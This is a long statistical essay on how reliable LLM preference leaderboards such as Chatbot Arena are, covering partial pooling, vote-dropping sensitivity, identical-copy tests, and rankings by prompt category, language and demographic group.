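With τ = 0.03 and 100 votes per category, pooling moves A's estimated win rate from 0.46 to 0.51 in category 10 and from 0.61 to 0.55 in category 1. The chance that B is really better in category 10 falls to about one in three, from 79% under the flat prior, which ignored the other nine categories. Pooling also cuts the typical error of a category's estimate from 0.05 to just under 0.03.

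If the analyst uses the estimated τ of zero, the weight is zero and all ten categories move to 0.53. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) discusses a similar, well-known case in which eight schools tested coaching for a college entrance exam. The estimated gains ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors of 9 to 18, and the best single estimate of the variation between schools was zero. A Bayesian analysis, which averages over plausible values of τ instead of choosing one, moved the estimates most of the way together, to between 5 and 11 points.

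Gelman and colleagues argue that pooling often removes the need for a separate multiple-comparisons correction, because it pulls extreme estimates towards the average. In simulations based on the schools, with small real differences between them, 7% of ordinary comparisons were significant, and only 63% of those had the right sign. With pooling, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right sign. But pooling can also find more differences than a standard correction does. It separated more pairs of US states by average mathematics score, which varies widely between states.

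### What pooling can hide

The formula moves the estimates for small groups the most, so it can hide a small group that really is different. Suppose people over 70 prefer B, with a true win rate for A of 0.40, while the overall rate is 0.53 and τ is 0.03. With 25 votes from this group, the pooled estimate averages 0.52 and wrongly puts A first. Those 25 votes alone would put A ahead only about 15% of the time. With 1,000 votes, the pooled estimate averages 0.43.

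The problem comes partly from the usual assumption that true win rates follow a normal distribution, which makes a group more than four standard deviations from the average almost impossible. A distribution with heavier tails pulls the estimates for outlying groups less strongly towards the average. Analysts can also pull a group's estimate towards those of similar groups instead of towards the average of all groups.

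A study should report τ with its interval, because readers can't tell from a single value how much the pooled results depend on τ. At τ = 0.07, the top of the interval in the A and B example, the estimate for category 10 would be 0.48 and B would lead. Printing the pooled and unpooled results side by side shows how far pooling moved each group's estimate. If a group matters and its two results disagree, the remedy is to collect more votes from that group.

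More votes help only if the study has identified the group. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, object that a single Bradley–Terry fit treats real disagreement as noise around a shared ranking. If nine users in ten choose A 57% of the time and the tenth chooses B 98% of the time, A wins 51.5% of all votes. But the average preference favours B if log-odds measure the strength of a preference, as they assume. One vote per person and task can't reveal this, however many people vote, because it shows only the average win rate. To detect it, a study needs several votes by the same person on the same task and pair of models.

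### Lessons from league tables

Health services faced similar problems when they began ranking hospitals and clinics. *Incorporating natural variation into IVF clinic league tables* (Lingsma, Eijkemans and Steyerberg, 2009) replaced the ranks of 13 Dutch fertility clinics with expected ranks, which account for chance variation. The expected ranks ran from 1.4 to 11.9 instead of 1 to 13, and some clinics were nearly indistinguishable.

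They also calculated "rankability", the share of the variation between clinics that reflects true differences. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Quality Indicators*, a study of Dutch breast cancer care, uses the formula τ²/(τ² + s²), where τ is the spread of true hospital effects and s² is the median squared standard error. The formula has the same form as the pooling weight. The study classes rankability under 50% as low and over 75% as high.

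On a leaderboard, the models take the place of the hospitals. If the true ratings of ten models have a standard deviation of 20 points, a category's rankability is about 42% with 1,000 evenly spread votes and about 88% with 10,000. A leaderboard can therefore have a reliable overall ranking but unreliable category rankings.

*Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data* warns that errors in recording joint replacements can also greatly change hospitals' ranks. It notes that the Swedish Knee Arthroplasty Register routinely publishes confidence intervals for ranks.

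### What a wrong choice costs

Someone who has to choose a model can't always wait for a resolved pair. Fortunately, choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal models costs little. If A's true win rate is 0.5 + δ, using B means getting the preferred answer on 2δ fewer of the prompts. Multiplying by the chance that B leads after n votes gives

average cost = 2δ × Φ(−2δ√n)

The average loss from picking the leader is small when the true margin δ is small, because the models are nearly equal, and when δ is large, because the votes rarely favor the wrong model. Its maximum over all values of δ is about 0.17/√n, where n is the number of votes. With 100 votes, picking the leader therefore loses at most about 1.7 preferred answers per 100 prompts on average. Votes don't record how much better an answer was, so this calculation can miss a model's rare but serious errors.

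Switching models by category is harder to justify. Following the A and B table would mean using B in categories 8, 9 and 10. If A's true win rate is 0.53 everywhere, this loses 6 preferred answers per 100 prompts in those categories and means maintaining two systems. Based on the pooled estimates, B is the better choice in category 10 only if τ exceeds about 0.043. At τ = 0.03, even someone who knew the true win rate in every category and always switched correctly would gain only about 5 preferred answers per 1,000 prompts over using A throughout.

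Publishing a ranking requires stronger evidence than making a private choice, because readers may take "B is best for category 10" as established, and some will act on it. Gelman and colleagues describe school districts that want to use similar comparisons to award merit pay or impose sanctions on teachers. For trials, Godolphin and colleagues recommend basing the interpretation on the pooled estimate when a test finds no evidence of subgroup differences. In the A and B example, a publisher following that advice would report a win rate of 0.53 for all ten categories and the interval of 0 to 0.07 for τ.

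## What happens when votes are repeated, dropped or altered

Researchers have tested the stability of Chatbot Arena's rankings by entering the same model twice, removing votes chosen to change the order, and replacing some votes with random ones.

### The same model entered twice

In March 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model without telling the site that they were the same (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

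The experiment was part of a criticism of Arena's private testing policy, which let a company test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues prove that selecting the best score this way is subject to the winner's curse, and argue that a company could therefore move up the ranking even by submitting identical copies of one model.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives the scores as 1,069 ± 27 and 1,054 (+18/−22) and attributes the 15-point gap to sampling noise. The arithmetic supports this, since the gap has a standard error of about 17 points and a 95% interval from about −19 to 49. Two identical models measured with the same precision would differ by 14 points on average, and by at least 15 points in about 38% of tests.

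Sampling error was enough to put four other models between two copies of the same model. A gap of 15 points corresponds to a win rate of 0.52, so a difference of four places can mean very little when models are this close.

The two sides also disagree about how much a company can gain by choosing its best score. At the precision of this experiment, publishing the better of two identical copies would add about 7 points on average, and the best of ten about 19. More votes reduce the gain. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain falls towards zero as new votes come in after release.

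Singh and colleagues report a much larger gain, about 100 points from testing ten versions, but in a simulation where the versions differ in quality, so the gain comes from choosing a better model as well as a lucky score. LMArena objects that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary. In a second live test, two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap could reflect both a real difference and sampling error, and one pair of scores can't separate the two.

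A single pair of identical copies isn't enough to test whether Arena's intervals are accurate. That would take many pairs. If the intervals are accurate, the 95% interval for the difference should exclude zero in about 5% of the pairs.

In a subgroup with a tenth of the votes, the average gap between identical copies would rise from 14 points to about 43.

### Dropping the most influential votes

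Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top of a ranking. Trying every combination is impossible, since 57,477 votes contain 1.65 billion pairs of votes alone. Their method uses an approximation to find promising votes and then checks the result exactly:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes. Choose one model inside the top k and one outside it, starting with the two closest scores.
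2. Estimate how much removing each vote would change the gap between those two scores.
3. Drop the votes that do most to keep the two models in their current order, up to a limit such as 1% of the data.
4. Refit the scores without those votes and check whether the order has changed.

The estimate in step 2 treats each vote as having a weight of 1 and calculates how fast the score gap changes as that weight falls. For a vote between models C and D, it is roughly

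influence on the gap ≈ leverage × (outcome − predicted probability that C wins)

The outcome is 1 if C wins and 0 if D wins, and the leverage measures how strongly votes between C and D affect the gap. Upsets have the most influence. If C has a 95% chance of winning, a win for D has 19 times the influence of a win for C.

The exact refit rules out false alarms, but the search can miss a smaller set of votes because some votes have little effect individually but a large effect together. The true minimum could therefore be lower than the numbers in this table.

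| Dataset | Votes | Dropped to change the leader | Dropped to change first place when ranking by intervals | Leader unchanged after dropping a random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 | 77 of 100 runs |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 | 100 of 100 |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 | 100 of 100 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 | 100 of 100 |
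| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 92 | 100 of 100 |

The top two models on Chatbot Arena were versions of GPT-4. In both dropped votes, the second-placed version lost to a much lower-ranked model, either Vicuna-13b or StripedHyena-Nous-7B. One prompt was a question about how to package Python classes, and the other was a request for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, which judged that a typical user would prefer GPT-4's answer in both cases.

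That doesn't make the two votes errors. A model that wins 95% of its votes still loses one in twenty, and the Bradley–Terry model allows for this. Deleting upsets only when they hurt the second-placed model gives it an unfair advantage.

Lower positions were also easy to change. Dropping three votes changed which models were in the top five, and dropping just one was enough to change the top ten or the top twenty.

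### Rankings that allow for uncertainty

The interval-based ranking in the table gives each model the best rank in Arena's rank spread, so several models can share first place. Huang and colleagues count any change in that group as a change in first place. On Chatbot Arena, Vision Arena and Search Arena, dropping votes brought another model into the tie for first. The remaining votes no longer separated that model from the leader, but they did not show that it was better. A change in first place on Search Arena could therefore take fewer dropped votes under the interval-based ranking (25) than a change of leader (61).

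In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) applied a stricter test to pairs of neighbouring models, requiring the lower-ranked model's whole confidence interval to end up above the other's. This took 13 times as many changes, on average, as reversing the two scores. For one pair on Webdev Arena, dropping 3 votes was enough to reverse the scores, but meeting the stricter test required dropping 342.

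In another analysis of the same 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, dropping five votes or reversing the winner in three changed the top-ranked model. Huang and colleagues changed it by dropping two, but neither search is guaranteed to find the minimum. Thirty random changes barely affected the overall ranking, whereas 30 targeted reversals swapped the order of about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models.

Removing a whole model had a larger effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model and its votes (6.2% of the total), 28 models changed rank, one by ten places. The votes on a widely compared model also help rank its opponents against each other.

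### Why some leaders are easier to displace

Huang and colleagues attribute Chatbot Arena's sensitivity mainly to small gaps between the top scores. Dropping two votes was enough to change the leader. After they removed all votes involving the second-placed model, it took 38 dropped votes, and after they removed the second- to fifth-placed models, it took 63.

They suggest that MT-Bench was more stable because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, mostly graduate students. Expert judges can't be the whole explanation, because changing the leader still took 1.67% of the votes on MT-Bench when a language model was the judge, compared with 0.02% on Chatbot Arena. The questions may matter, although Lee's comparison of the two datasets did not settle this. MT-Bench also had six models and about 224 votes per pair, while Chatbot Arena had 64 models and about 29 votes per pair.

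A ranking can be fragile even without careless voters. In a ranking of basketball teams, where the score decides each game, dropping 17 of 109,892 results changed which team ranked first.

### Worst-case dropping and random resampling

With only two models, it is easy to see what worst-case dropping measures. If A leads B by 20 votes, dropping 21 of A's wins puts B ahead. As a share of all n votes, the number to drop is approximately

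share to drop ≈ 2δ = z/√n

where δ is the observed margin and z is the margin in standard errors. A lead of two standard errors disappears after dropping 20% of 100 votes, 2% of 10,000 votes or 0.2% of a million. A very large study can therefore resolve a pair even though dropping less than 1% of its votes, chosen for the purpose, would reverse the order.

The opposite can happen in a small study. In the A and B example, A led by 530 votes to 470, so reversing the order would take 61 dropped votes, or 6.1%. That is a larger share than for any dataset in the table, yet the 95% confidence interval for A's win rate included 50%. In category 7, where A led 52 to 48, reversing the order would take dropping 5% of the votes, but a new sample would reverse it about 39% of the time. A fixed threshold such as 1% therefore makes small subgroups look more reliable than they are.

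Randomly dropped votes come from both sides and largely cancel out. If the analyst drops a share α of the votes, the refitted score gap varies around the original gap with a standard deviation of about

standard error × √(α/(1 − α))

Dropping 1% of the votes produces only a tenth of the ordinary sampling variation, but Chatbot Arena's leader still changed in 23 of 100 runs. This implies a lead of only about 0.07 standard errors, so a fresh sample of the same size would reverse the top two about 48% of the time. The change of leader after two votes were removed therefore mostly shows that the top two scores were almost equal.

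Finding the same leader in all 100 runs is weak evidence of stability when each run drops only a random 1% of the votes. A lead of 0.3 standard errors would survive nearly every such deletion, but a fresh sample would reverse it about 42% of the time. Dropping a random half of the votes is a better test because the results vary as much as in a full bootstrap, though both methods overstate confidence in the leader when models are nearly tied.

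Worst-case dropping can still be useful because random resampling assumes that the collected votes resemble future ones. Huang and colleagues note in a keynote abstract that the tasks behind a ranking are rarely a perfect random sample of the tasks people will have later. If a few votes determine the leader, a small difference between the two sets of tasks could change it. Tamara Broderick, a co-author, told MIT News that such a ranking "might not be the end-all-be-all". To change the leader, though, the difference in tasks would have to favour the same model consistently, as the chosen deletions do.

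### Replacing votes with random ones

Some visitors may vote without reading the answers. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) simulated this with about 55,000 released Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models. It treated the original ranking as correct, replaced a share of the votes with random ones, and tracked three arbitrarily chosen models.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
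|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |

With 10% random votes, one model fell five places, another rose five, and the third stayed put. Llama-2-13b-chat fell at 5% and rose at 10%, which suggests chance rather than a steady effect of careless voting. Together, the three models appear in fewer than 10% of the votes, so their scores are relatively uncertain. Zhao and colleagues report one rank for each setting, so it is unclear how much the ranks would vary with a new draw of random votes.

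Random votes pull win rates towards 0.5. If 10% of votes are coin tosses, a win rate of 0.60 becomes 0.59 on average, and the better of two models is still expected to lead. Reversals come from the added noise. For two evenly matched models, replacing a tenth of the votes changes the win rate by a little under half a standard error, whereas the win rates from two independent samples typically differ by 1.4 standard errors. The five-place moves are therefore probably smaller than those a fresh set of votes would cause.

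Deliberate voting for one model adds bias instead of noise. Zhao and colleagues tested this with three models, replacing 10% of the votes with votes for the chosen model, and each rose by at least four places. Collecting more votes doesn't remove this effect if the share of biased votes stays the same.

Careless votes are also hard to filter out by looking for disagreement, because careful raters can disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions carefully, with no time limit, and found very low agreement among them.

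### Repeating the tests in subgroups

These studies tested whole arenas, so their counts do not apply to a single category or age band. A category with 5.5% of the 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes would contain about 3,160 votes, nearly as many as MT-Bench has. But those votes would be spread over 64 models, leaving only 1.6 per pair of models, compared with 224 in MT-Bench.

Researchers could enter the same model twice and compare the copies in every subgroup. They could run a similar test on existing votes by randomly assigning each of a model's votes to one of two made-up copies and refitting the scores. Each copy would have about half of the original votes, so the gap between them would usually be larger than if each had a full set.

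A split-half test checks a whole subgroup ranking by dividing the subgroup's voters at random into two halves, ranking the models in each half, and repeating this many times. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) uses this approach in comparing people's preferences for text and audio. The two formats had the same winner on only 53 of 100 prompts. This may not mean that format changes preferences, because in the paper's follow-up experiments, two random halves of the people judging the same format agreed on only about 55% of winners.

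When a few people vote often, the analyst should also run the worst-case dropping test by removing all of a person's votes at once, instead of single votes. If removing one person's votes changes which model leads in an age band, the result depends on who happened to take part. Even if changing the leader requires removing ten people, the analyst needs to resample the voters to estimate how often a new group would choose a different leader.

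## Rankings within prompt categories and languages

Two 2026 analyses of the same public release of Arena votes reached nearly opposite conclusions about subgroups. The release covers mid-April to late July 2025 and is called "140k", although *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) counts 135,634 votes on 53 models. In March, Avelar Menendez and colleagues ranked ten models in ten prompt categories and found that the votes rarely identify a leader. In May, Moondra and colleagues ranked 52 models in separate languages and concluded that the overall ranking hides clear preferences within each language, which conflict across languages.

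### Ten models in ten categories

The March analysis drops ties and gives each model a score that depends on the prompt:

score = baseline + sum of the model's adjustments for the prompt's tags

The release has ten tags, listed in the table below. The fit gives each of the ten chosen models a baseline and ten adjustments, for a total of 110 parameters. Only 99 are free, because only differences between models matter. The fit uses only votes between two of these ten models. If the release's votes were spread evenly over its 1,378 pairs of models, the 45 pairs in this analysis would have about 4,400 votes, including ties.

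Avelar Menendez and colleagues use this single fit to calculate where each model would rank on a prompt with exactly one tag. They build a 95% rank set for each model from score differences.

| Only tag on the prompt | Predicted leader | Leader's rank set | Models that could be first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen-Max | 1 to 4 | 4 |
| Creative writing | DeepSeek-R1 | 1 to 7 | 6 |
| Complexity | ChatGPT-4o | 1 to 5 | 5 |
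| Creativity | Grok-4 | 1 to 2 | 2 |
| Domain knowledge | Grok-4 | 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Problem solving | DeepSeek-R1 | 1 to 8 | 8 |
| Real world | ChatGPT-4o | 1 to 4 | 4 |
| Specificity | Grok-4 | 1 | 1 |
| Technical accuracy | ChatGPT-4o | 1 to 6 | 6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen-Max | 1 to 7 | 6 |

At least two models could rank first in nine of the ten categories. In problem solving, eight models could rank first, including Amazon's Nova-Pro, whose rank set runs from 1 to 10. Rank sets contain an average of 6.75 of the ten possible ranks.

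These sets are marginal, but they still give a valid list of possible leaders within one category, because the list omits the truly best model at most 5% of the time. Across all 100 sets, about five could be wrong on average. Simultaneous sets could only make the lists longer.

Specificity is the only category with a single possible leader, Grok-4, whose rank set contains only first place. A reader who singles out this result as the most striking of 100 needs a wider set to account for that selection. Votes for Grok-4 were also collected over the shortest period, because it was released on 9 July 2025, about two weeks before the data end.

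The sets give only limited evidence that models change position between categories. For eight of the ten models, at least one rank is in all ten of the model's sets, which is consistent with a constant position. The exceptions are Grok-4, ranked first on specificity but between 6 and 10 on problem solving, and Qwen-Max, ranked between 1 and 4 on code but between 6 and 10 on specificity. A direct test of the differences between categories could detect smaller changes.

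### Prompts with exactly one tag

Few real prompts may have the specificity tag and no other. Seven of the ten tags are Arena's criteria for hard prompts. In *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) applied these criteria to more than a million prompts with the help of a language model, and about 20% of the prompts met at least six of the seven. Their example of a prompt with one tag is "what is cake", which is tagged as real world. A request for ten sentences ending in the word "apple" has three tags (specificity, creativity and real world).

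Avelar Menendez and colleagues do not report how many prompts have exactly one tag. Their method does not need such prompts, because it can estimate the effect of specificity from prompts with several tags by removing the effects of the other tags. This works only if the effects are additive. If Grok-4 did well on specific requests only when they were also creative, the formula would still attribute part of that success to specificity alone.

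Their baseline has a similar problem. They call it a model's "intrinsic" ranking, but it applies to prompts with no tags, such as "hello" in the 2024 example.

A model can also rank lower on a combination of tags than on any of them alone. On a complex coding prompt with six tags (code, complexity, domain knowledge, problem solving, real world and technical accuracy), the fit puts Grok-4 last, with a rank set containing only 10, although it ranks ninth or better on each tag alone. This happens because the six-tag score equals the sum of the six one-tag scores minus five times the baseline, and Grok-4 has a high baseline.

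Prompts that combine several tags are closer to what people type, and they provide the clearest contrast in the study. On a creative prompt with four tags, Grok-4's rank set again contains only rank 1, while Qwen-Max's runs from 4 to 10. On the coding prompt, Qwen-Max's set runs from 1 to 3. These sets are also marginal, and they come from the same fit as the one-tag results, so they do not independently confirm those results.

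### Longer and longer prompts

The analysis of prompt length is an example of a fit that extends beyond most of its data. Avelar Menendez and colleagues used five models and an older release of about 55,000 votes, and fitted each model's score as a linear function of prompt length in tokens. The rank sets in this example are simultaneous.

| Prompt length in tokens | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-0613 | Vicuna-7b |
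|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 88 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 131 to 240 | 1 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 5 |
| 240 to 351 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 5 |
| 470 to 974 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Over 1,127 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |

Vicuna-7b, a small open model, has the lowest fitted score on short prompts and the highest on every prompt longer than 455 tokens, including prompts too long for it to process. The rank sets do not support that lead, since they include every position for Vicuna-7b from 240 tokens onwards.

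Arena puts the share of prompts above 500 tokens at about 10%, so the slopes of the lines depend mostly on short prompts. Any error in a slope causes an error in the line that grows in proportion to prompt length. On very long prompts the ranking depends only on the slopes, and the data do not distinguish the slopes of any two of the five models.

### The case for separate language rankings

Moondra and colleagues use far more of the 140k release. Their data cover 52 models and 116 languages, with 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties, which they count as half-wins. They fit a separate Bradley–Terry ranking to each language, language family and task, and to combinations such as Portuguese creative writing. They include every group with at least 50 votes, which gives 388 subgroup rankings.

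Moondra and colleagues' best evidence comes from comparing groups of votes defined by language or task with groups that have no reason to differ. The spread, or gap between a ranking's highest and lowest scores, is much wider for rankings by language and language family than for the global ranking. It is also wider than for rankings fitted to random groups of votes or to votes from the same hour. Language rankings also give the actual winners of their own votes higher probabilities than the global ranking does. Rankings by task alone show neither difference. Moondra and colleagues conclude that people who write in the same language largely agree, and that the global ranking averages conflicting preferences across languages into something close to noise.

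Model rankings could plausibly differ by language, since a model can easily be better in English than in Thai. But comparing language groups with random groups is fair only if the random groups were as small, and the language rankings' better fit matters only if those rankings also predict votes not used to fit them.

### Votes that cancel

Moondra and colleagues also report that 72.28% of decisive votes cancel out ("nearly two-thirds" in their abstract). A vote for A over B cancels if they can pair it with a vote for B over A. For one pair of models with n decisive votes,

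share cancelled = 2 × (votes for the less popular model) / n

Votes normally cancel even when every voter has the same preferences. Suppose everyone chooses A with probability 0.6. In 100 votes, A gets about 60 and B about 40, so about 80 votes cancel. With many votes, the share that cancels approaches 2(1 − p), where p is the leader's win rate. A share of 72% corresponds to an average win rate of 0.64 for the leader of each pair, or a gap of about 100 rating points.

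Each pair of models has 67 decisive votes on average. If the paper's global scores described every voter in every language, roughly three-quarters of the votes would still cancel, which is about as much cancelling as the study found.

Votes also cancel less in smaller groups. In a group with one vote per pair, no votes can cancel. Splitting the votes into small groups therefore makes voters appear to agree more, even when the split is random.

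### Fifty points and a win rate of 0.53

The abstract describes the top 50 models as statistically indistinguishable, with win rates of at most 0.53. That figure comes from Arena's website, where the top 50 models were within 50 points of each other in early May 2026. On the Elo scale, however, a 50-point gap means a win rate of 0.57. The paper defines its scores with base 10 but uses base e in its conversion table, which gives the lower figure:

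1 / (1 + e^(−50/400)) = 0.531

In Moondra and colleagues' global ranking, the first model has 1,144 points and the fiftieth and last has 876. That 268-point gap implies that the first model would beat the last 82% of the time if the scores use base 10, but only 67% of the time if they use base e. Base e cannot be right, because the paper also reports that the winner's predicted probability under this ranking was at least 70% in 10.3% of votes.

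Nor would a win rate of 0.53 make two models indistinguishable, given a few thousand direct votes.

### Too few votes to connect 52 models

Votes can rank two models only if a chain of comparisons links them. Linking 52 models takes votes on at least 51 different pairs, so a group of 50 votes can't rank them all. Real votes also repeat some pairs and leave out some models. If 50 decisive votes fell on random pairs of equally good models, about seven of the 52 models would not appear, and about twelve more would appear but never win.

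Even a fully linked set of models may have no finite scores. Finite scores require that, for every way of splitting the models into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. A single model with only wins or only losses violates this condition. If the models are equally good, pairs are random and there are no ties, about 400 votes give a 95% chance of finite scores. Ties reduce this number somewhat, while large differences between models increase it.

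When no votes link two groups of models, the order between the groups depends on the software's settings. A footnote in Moondra and colleagues gives an example from Italian creative writing. Voters preferred a Llama 4 model to GPT-4.1 Mini, and o3 to an experimental Amazon model, but nobody compared a model from one pair with a model from the other. The fitted ranking still placed o3 and the Amazon model between the other two.

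### Smaller groups have wider spreads and a better fit

Sampling error spreads scores out more when there are fewer votes. This table gives the expected spread for 52 equally good models, with votes divided evenly over all pairs.

| Decisive votes in the group | Expected spread from chance alone |
|---|---|
| 89,193 | 27 points |
| 10,000 | 80 points |
| 1,000 | 250 points |
| 500 | 355 points |

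The paper's global ranking spans 277 points. Even if all 52 models were identical, a ranking based on a group of 1,000 votes would span almost as many points by chance.

According to the abstract, grouping by language increases the spread by two orders of magnitude. A hundredfold increase from 277 points would be 27,700 points, or odds of about 10^69 to 1 that the top model beats the bottom one. No set of votes could support such odds. A fit produces scores this far apart when some models win or lose all of their votes in a group and the software stops at an arbitrary large number.

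Moondra and colleagues do not give the size of their random groups. If the hourly groups are the 24 hours of the day, each has about 4,500 votes. Task groups are large too. Mathematics makes up about 7% of prompts in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which would be about 7,500 votes. The smallest language groups have 50 votes. The groupings with wide spreads therefore include the smallest groups, a pattern that sampling error would also produce.

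The comparison of fit also favors small groups, because Moondra and colleagues test each ranking on the same votes they used to estimate it. They note this for the global ranking, but it matters much more for small groups. One of their measures is log loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the ranking gave to the actual winner. If the models were equally good, the best possible log loss would be 0.693, the same as guessing with a fair coin. Fitting 52 scores to 500 votes would lower it to about 0.64 on those votes but raise it to about 0.74 on new votes from the same people.

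People who vote repeatedly can also make the votes in a small language group agree for reasons unrelated to language. The release groups votes into sessions, each probably by one person. According to LMArena, about 70% of votes are the first in their session, but the longest session has 118 votes, more than twice the minimum for a language group. Votes within a session also share content, since each new pair of models receives the answer that won the previous round. A small language group may get its votes from only a few sessions, whereas a random group draws from many.

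### Grok-4 in the Afro-Asiatic languages

In the May paper, Grok-4 ranks third globally but last of 52 in the Afro-Asiatic language family, which includes Arabic, Hausa and Maltese. The paper does not report how many votes the family has, or how many of them involve Grok-4.

Both numbers are probably small. *mR3* (2025) reports that English accounts for 52% of the release, Polish for 10%, Russian for 7% and Chinese for 5%, the four largest shares. Grok-4 was available for only the last 16 of the 99 days. With an even share of the votes in that period, it would have about 34 votes in the Afro-Asiatic family if the whole family had 5% of the release, and about seven if it had 1%. Arena may show new models more often than that, but the votes would still be few. A model that loses all its votes in a subgroup lands at the bottom even if it has only three or four. Grok-4 may be poor at Arabic,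 but its position alone is weak evidence for that.

Smaller shifts have a similar explanation. Moondra and colleagues report that the top five models' ranks within language families differ from their global ranks by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok-4 has 1,093 points in the global ranking and the fifteenth model has 1,036, so an error of 57 points would lower Grok-4 by about twelve places. The standard error of a score in a group with 1,000 evenly spread votes is about 55 points.

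### Five rankings that cover 96% of votes

Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the global ranking with a small portfolio of subgroup rankings. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the winner at least a chosen probability of winning, and a portfolio covers a vote if at least one of its rankings does. Five rankings cover over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking at the same threshold.

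Five random rankings could do about as well. A random ranking places the winner of a given vote above the loser half the time, so at least one of five does so with probability 1 − (1/2)^5, or 97%. If the scores in each ranking are far enough apart, almost all of these votes also meet the probability threshold. Small groups produce such widely spaced scores. One of the paper's portfolios, for a threshold of 65%, combines rankings for Thai prompts, Dutch creativity, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian domain knowledge.

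In the calculation, any ranking can also cover any vote, so a ranking from Thai prompts can cover a vote on a German prompt. High coverage therefore does not show that people who share a language share preferences, and a new user cannot use it to choose which of the five rankings to follow.

### Testing languages on new votes

A fair test of the language rankings would have three steps:

1. Divide the sessions in each language at random into a fitting set and a test set.
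2. Fit one ranking to the language's fitting set, and another to the same number of votes from random sessions in all languages.
3. Compare how well the two rankings predict the votes in the language's test set.

If the language ranking predicts better, preferences or model quality differ by language. If the two rankings predict equally well, the wide spreads and good fit came from the size of the groups. People also ask different things in different languages, so matching the mix of tasks in the two fitting sets would help separate the effect of language from the effect of task.

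No published analysis of this release appears to include such a test. The closest is Khalaf, Wang and colleagues' *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026). They kept 23 models and the four largest languages, which left 26,172 English, 4,842 Polish, 3,530 Russian and 2,565 Chinese votes. They calculated a "lottery" instead of a ranking. A lottery picks a model at random, with probabilities chosen so that no rival beats it on average. They fitted lotteries to 80% of the votes and tested them on the other 20%. The standard lottery's win rate was about six percentage points lower on the test votes.

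Khalaf and colleagues also designed lotteries to protect the worst-served language. These lost only about two points on new votes and did better on those votes for the languages with the lowest win rates, which is some evidence of real differences between languages. But the protective lotteries also spread their choices over more models, which reduces the effect of noise even if all languages have the same preferences. A comparison with random groups of the same sizes would distinguish between the two explanations. The test also has little data for the smaller languages, since a fifth of the Chinese votes is about two per pair of models.

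The same paper lists the pairs of models whose rankings differ most between languages. In the first pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash is preferred to Claude Opus 4 on Chinese (5 votes), Polish (17) and Russian (10) prompts, while Opus is preferred on English prompts (54). If the two models were equally good, the three languages with fewer votes would all differ from English by chance one time in eight, and there were 253 pairs to search.

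Two other sources suggest caution about large differences. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that allowing for cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which a single score per language model cannot represent, barely improves predictions of new Arena votes. That study did not divide votes by language. Arena compared its category leaderboards and found fairly high rank correlations, with differences "on the smaller side, although not insignificant". Among languages, Korean had weaker correlations with the rest, but this need not mean that Korean speakers have different preferences, because fewer votes would also weaken a correlation.

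Even if languages differ, the global ranking can be a better guide for a language's speakers than that language's own ranking. With 52 models and evenly spread votes, the standard error of a score is about 17 points for Polish, 24 for Chinese and 55 for a language with 1,000 votes. If models' true scores among Polish speakers typically differ from their global scores by 10 points, less than the 17-point standard error, the global ranking is more accurate for those speakers than a ranking based on Polish votes alone. Partial pooling would be slightly more accurate than either.

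## Rankings within demographic groups

Arena's public vote data includes the language of the prompt but not the voter's age, ethnicity or politics. To rank models for demographic groups, researchers have to recruit voters and ask about their backgrounds. Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online research, did this for a leaderboard called HUMAINE. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow describe the leaderboard in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* and report that model rankings vary more with voters' age than with their ethnicity or politics.

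### How HUMAINE collected its votes

Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models side by side, for at least three turns. The participant then picked a winner or declared a tie on each of four particular qualities and overall. The main ranking uses the overall answers, of which only about 10% were ties.

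The study divides participants in the US and UK into 22 groups, or strata. Each country has three age bands (18–34, 35–54, and 55 and over) and four ethnic groups. The US also has three political groups, and the UK has five. Each stratum has between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

The strata overlap, so a young Democrat's vote can help rank models both for young people and for Democrats. The study has 119,890 judgements, or about 23,978 comparisons with five answers each, and an average comparison counts in about two strata. The age bands within a country share no votes, so analysts can compare them directly.

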